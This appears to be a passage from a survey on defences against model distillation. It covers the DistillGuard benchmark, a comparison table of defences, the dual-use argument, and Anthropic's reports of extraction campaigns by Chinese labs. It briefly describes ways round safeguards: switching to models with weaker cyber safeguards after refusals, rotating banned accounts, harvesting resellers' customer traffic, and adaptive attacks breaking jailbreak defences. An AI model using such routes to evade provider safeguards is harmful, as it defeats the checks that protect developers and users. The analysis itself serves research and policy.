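The defences described so far are hard to compare because their inventors used different teachers, students and tests. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine defence settings with a single procedure. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation. Jiang applied each defence to the same stored answers and fine-tuned a student, a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights, on each result. Jiang then tested each student on MATH-500, HumanEval+ (164 Python problems) and MT-Bench (80 conversations that a language model marks out of ten).

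### Nine settings in one experiment

Jiang uses one measure for the student and one for the customer. Let $S_1$ and $S_d$ be the student's scores after training on ordinary and defended answers, and let $T$ and $T_d$ be the teacher's own scores without and with the defence. Then

$$\text{DE}=\frac{S_d}{S_1},\qquad \text{DC}=1-\frac{T_d}{T}$$

DE (distillation effectiveness) is 1 when the defence has no effect on the student. DC (distillation cost) is the share of its score that the teacher loses. The table shows each defence at its strongest setting, with DC averaged over the three tests.

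| Defence | Student, MATH-500 | Student, HumanEval+ | Student, MT-Bench | Average DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – |
| Paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Cutting replies at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Removing the reasoning | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1% |

Only removing the reasoning had a large effect, and only on mathematics, where it more than halved the student's score. It did not harm the student's programming, where the apparent improvement to 93.9% amounts to four problems out of 164. Jiang's procedure removed the explanation from a programming answer but kept the whole function, which is itself a worked solution.

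Deliberate mistakes harmed the teacher much more than the student. Answering 30% of prompts wrongly lowered the teacher's MATH-500 score by 23.5% and the student's by less than 2%. Jiang points out that a copier could also check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

The main result needs careful interpretation because the teacher ran with its thinking mode off, so the reasoning that Jiang removed was the working in the visible answer. A customer who asked a mathematics question would get only the final answer, such as "42", which is a much harsher restriction than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic impose. The defence also lowered the teacher's own MATH-500 score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang does not explain this drop, and deleting the working shouldn't make a correct final answer wrong. If the procedure often deleted or garbled the answer as well, the student trained on damaged answers, and its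 fall to 31.4% overstates the effect of missing reasoning.

The failures of the other defences are also less informative than they look. DE leaves out the undistilled baseline, so it can't show whether the student had gained anything that a defence could remove. In work on reconstructing traces, Zhang and colleagues measured 71.2% on MATH-500 for a Qwen2.5 model of this size before any distillation. Their test conditions may have differed, but if the figure is roughly right for Jiang's student, ordinary distillation hadn't improved its mathematics at all. Paraphrasing also had an unusual handicap because Jiang used a second copy of the student model as the paraphraser, which probably put the teacher's answers into wording that was easy for the student to learn.

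Jiang acknowledges that the teacher and student come from related families and that the student is passive. The comparison also leaves out every method that changes how the teacher samples tokens, including antidistillation sampling.

### The defences side by side

The next table lists the language-model defences from the earlier sections. For each one, it gives the largest reported drop in a student's performance at a setting that lowered the teacher's by no more than about 20 points. The test column leaves out the inventors' own trials with passive students. Empty cells mark what the researchers did not measure.

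| Defence | Best reported loss to the student | Loss to the teacher | Extra computation | Who bears the cost | Strongest test faced | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | Below undistilled baseline, GSM8K | 20 points | About 3 times the generation time | All users | Deleting repetition, extra queries and a chosen first word | Almost nothing |
| Product-of-Experts | 18 points, GSM8K | 5 points | 1.6 times the generation time | All users | Reweighting the traces | 8 points |
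| DOGe | 39 points, common-sense questions | Up to 2.4 points | None | All users | Rerun by another team | 0.5 to 2.5 points |
| Matrix applied to token scores | 6.8 points, MATH | 3.4 points | One small multiplication per token | All users | Students it was not trained against | 4.5 points, GSM8K |
| CALA | 9.8 points, GSM8K | 9.5 points | 22% more time | All users | Discarding the least likely fifth of traces | About 6 points |
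| PART | 18 points, AIME 2024 | None | About 4% | Readers of the reasoning | | |
| Instruction-based rewriting | 49 points, GSM8K | None | | Readers of the reasoning | Paraphrasing tool | All of it |
| TARS | Student at 11.9%, MATH | None | | Readers of the reasoning | Four queries per problem | All of it |
| Style steering | 32%, GSM8K | Almost none | 18% more time | Flagged accounts, honest ones included | Rewriting by a language model | Little or nothing |
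| Summaries in place of traces | 11.8 points, SEC-bench Pro | None | | Developers who need to check the reasoning | Expanding the summaries, then RL | Almost nothing on mathematics |
| Protected reasoning blocks | | | | Developers who shorten long sessions | Six AI attackers | 0.2 to 0.9% of attempts succeeded |
| Account and usage limits | | | | New, unverified and wrongly flagged customers | Real campaigns | 1 to 10% of the extraction Anthropic could detect |

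The rows do not form a ranking, because a ten-point loss means something different for a student with one billion weights than for one with 32 billion, and the order can change with the benchmark. For example, Dao and colleagues found CALA clearly ahead of ADS on GSM8K, but the margins narrowed on MMLU.

The column for the teacher's loss counts only correct answers, so it understates the harm to users from any method that edits finished reasoning. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues explicitly define success as lowering the student's accuracy by more than a margin $\delta$ while lowering the teacher's by no more than $\epsilon$. By this measure, the teacher loses nothing when a trace is cut to two words if the final answer stays right, even though a customer who wanted to follow the argument has lost nearly all of it.

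"All of it" appears twice in the last column, both times after a weak test. Libon and colleagues give a historical reason to expect worse results against attackers who try harder. Researchers proposed defences against doctored images, imitation of artists' styles and jailbreaks, and tested them on attackers who didn't adapt, but adaptive attackers later broke them. Libon and colleagues also warn that a defence which seems to work can do more damage than having none if companies and lawmakers rely on it and stop looking for something better.

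The last two rows have no figure for the student because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published the scores of a student trained on whatever still got through. They counted successful attempts and extracted tokens instead.

### Why a useful answer also teaches

No defence in the table deprives a determined copier of much without also depriving the customer of something. Jiang argues that this is not a coincidence, as do Javaheri and colleagues. Customers pay for a model to turn their questions into good answers, and distillation uses the same question-answer pairs to train a student to do this too. The student can learn from any content left in an answer, so a defence can withhold content from the student only by withholding it from the customer as well.

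Javaheri and colleagues also doubt that a strong defence would sell if it made the model harder to use, since customers would choose ease of use over protection.

The argument doesn't always hold, because customers and student models use text differently. PART rewrites traces but keeps most of their content, yet every student did worse when trained on the rewritten version. Fang and colleagues look for information that helps a student but that most customers never use, such as the scores of tokens the model didn't choose. Someone who asks for a bug fix may need only the fix and not the reasoning behind it, whereas OpenAI's students learned more from exact traces than from summaries.

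When a defence changes only the form of a text, a copier with a decent language model can often change it back, as happened with style steering. When a provider withholds the reasoning, a student model can still learn a great deal from the remaining answers and actions, as Kopiczko and colleagues found with agents. Providers can therefore limit some of what a student learns, but how much depends on how far the customer's needs differ from the student's. Those needs differ little for a mathematical proof and more for a long search through someone's code.

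Ngo and Chattopadhyay, who propose their own defence, concede that it is harder to protect against distillation while keeping the text natural-sounding and just as useful when the student model sees only text.

### Refusing questions in a narrow field

A provider can avoid a general trade-off between protection and usefulness to honest users by accepting the loss of usefulness in one small area. Javaheri and colleagues consider this sensible for cyberattacks, where the danger is high and which most customers never ask about.

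Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which refusals seem to have protected a model from distillation. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, built hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws and tried to collect solutions from Claude Fable. Refusals from Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. Its researchers then switched to collecting solutions from the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

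Anthropic's own research points to a second limit. It found that a student distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, apparently because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. If it is large, refusing questions about hacking protects much less than it seems to, because a copier could still get some of the hacking skill from answers to ordinary programming questions.

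The same dilemma arises within the narrow field. In the same publication, Anthropic describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins and venoms, mostly for medical purposes. Its biological filter let most of this through by design, because the same work can lead to a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic concludes that filters alone can't separate the two, and that only users whose identity and institution it has checked should have access to such abilities.

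### Limiting accounts instead of answers

The dual-use argument concerns individual answers. A copier may want a hundred thousand proofs where a mathematics student wants only one, so a provider could leave every answer intact and look for customers who collect too many. Javaheri and colleagues call this a batch-level defence and consider it the most promising direction. It could also catch people who use a model to grade another model's answers, or who search for jailbreaks by sending huge numbers of automated queries. Javaheri and colleagues thought that providers mostly detected copying campaigns afterwards, although Anthropic has since closed some accounts within two hours.

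Anthropic's September figures suggest that volume is a useful signal, at least against careless copiers. Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. With a cap of 100 exchanges a day per account, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts to reach that peak. But when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba soon moved its traffic to another. Resellers expect bans, and CNAS found that one of them, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

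A more serious problem is that copiers can collect the conversations of real customers. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from services that sit between users and Claude. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to record what its customers asked and received. These customers want help with their own work, so their requests are honest. A provider that examines a whole batch of this traffic faces the same difficulty as with a single question.

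Anthropic made these attributions and has published no records that would let outsiders check them. If they are right, the provider has to identify the reseller rather than the behaviour of its users, and blocking the reseller also cuts off those users. Some live in countries where they can't buy Claude legally, and others may have found a lower price.

### Protection that only buys time

A defence could be valuable to a developer even if it only delays copying. Suppose a company releases a new flagship model every six months and rivals take three months to copy each one. The company then has a unique product to sell for three months of every six. A defence that adds three months to the copying would double that period.

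According to CNAS, months of delay may matter more than usual because models are taking over more AI research. A company that copies today's model can use it to build the next one, so the gain compounds. But the delay lasts only as long as the best-protected model has no good substitute. Zhipu's switch from Fable to a rival's model shows how short the delay can be, although Zhipu may have learned less from the substitute.

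None of the experiments measures how long a defence delays a copier. Researchers report how much worse a student scores after a fixed amount of training, but a provider that wants to slow copying needs to know how many extra weeks or dollars the copier needs to reach the score it would have reached without the defence. The extra time and cost are probably very small for ADS, but could be substantial for hidden reasoning on security tasks.

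### The dispute over preventing copying

The commercial case for preventing distillation is that it protects developers' investment. Epoch AI, cited by CNAS, projects that the cost of a frontier training run will pass $1 billion by 2027. Developers will find that cost harder to recover if a rival can sell a similar model without paying for the research. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the White House memo of April 2026 says that copies fall short of the originals but sell for less. Developers have kept investing during the alleged copying, so it has not removed their incentive to invest, though they might have invested more without it.

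The security case rests on who obtains the model as well as on the missing safeguards. CNAS notes that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a firm on a system powered by DeepSeek. That makes the quality of DeepSeek's models a security concern, but it doesn't show how much distillation improved them. CNAS acknowledges that public benchmark results can't settle this. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, and either distillation or a decision to focus on commercially valuable skills would produce that pattern.

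The way companies copy models can also harm people outside the dispute. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the replies for training, and that some of those requests contained working passwords and company secrets.

A cheap copy hurts the original developer but benefits almost everyone who buys it. CNAS notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax or Moonshot on their clouds, alongside the American models that those developers allegedly copied. Presumably customers want these models. Stronger protection would leave customers with fewer choices and give the leading developers more power over prices. These drawbacks matter less if the copies are unsafe, but the safety argument applies mainly to a few dangerous skills, and most customers want help with spreadsheets and code.

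Research also depends on distillation. The Frontier Model Forum says authorised distillation produces models small enough to run on a user's own device. The Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. But some useful distillation is unauthorised. Stanford's Alpaca project trained a small Llama model on 52,000 examples written by GPT-3.5. Jiang cites it as proof that distillation threatens commercial services, but it was also open university research of a kind that strict enforcement would prevent.

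Developers trained their models on much of the public internet without asking most of the people who wrote it, so it is awkward for them to argue that learning from someone else's text without permission is theft. They can reply that reading a public page is different from opening thousands of accounts with stolen credit cards, and Anthropic defines illicit distillation as covert and industrial in scale, and typically enabled by fraud. This is a good answer where there is fraud, but it does not justify OpenAI's broader rule, which also forbids customers who pay under their own names from training competing models on the answers they bought.

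The politics make it harder to judge the facts. The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes Qian as saying that beliefs about China's rise in AI are shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". Lawfare welcomes the government's attention but doubts that its plan will frighten Chinese laboratories.

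Stopping fraud and guarding the most dangerous skills are the easiest aims to justify, because neither requires accepting that a company owns everything a reader could learn from its answers. Pursuing them also mostly inconveniences fairly small groups, such as security researchers who have to prove who they are. Protecting a general model from all imitation is harder to justify, because it burdens every developer who can't read the reasoning they pay for, while much of the benefit goes to the company that sells it.
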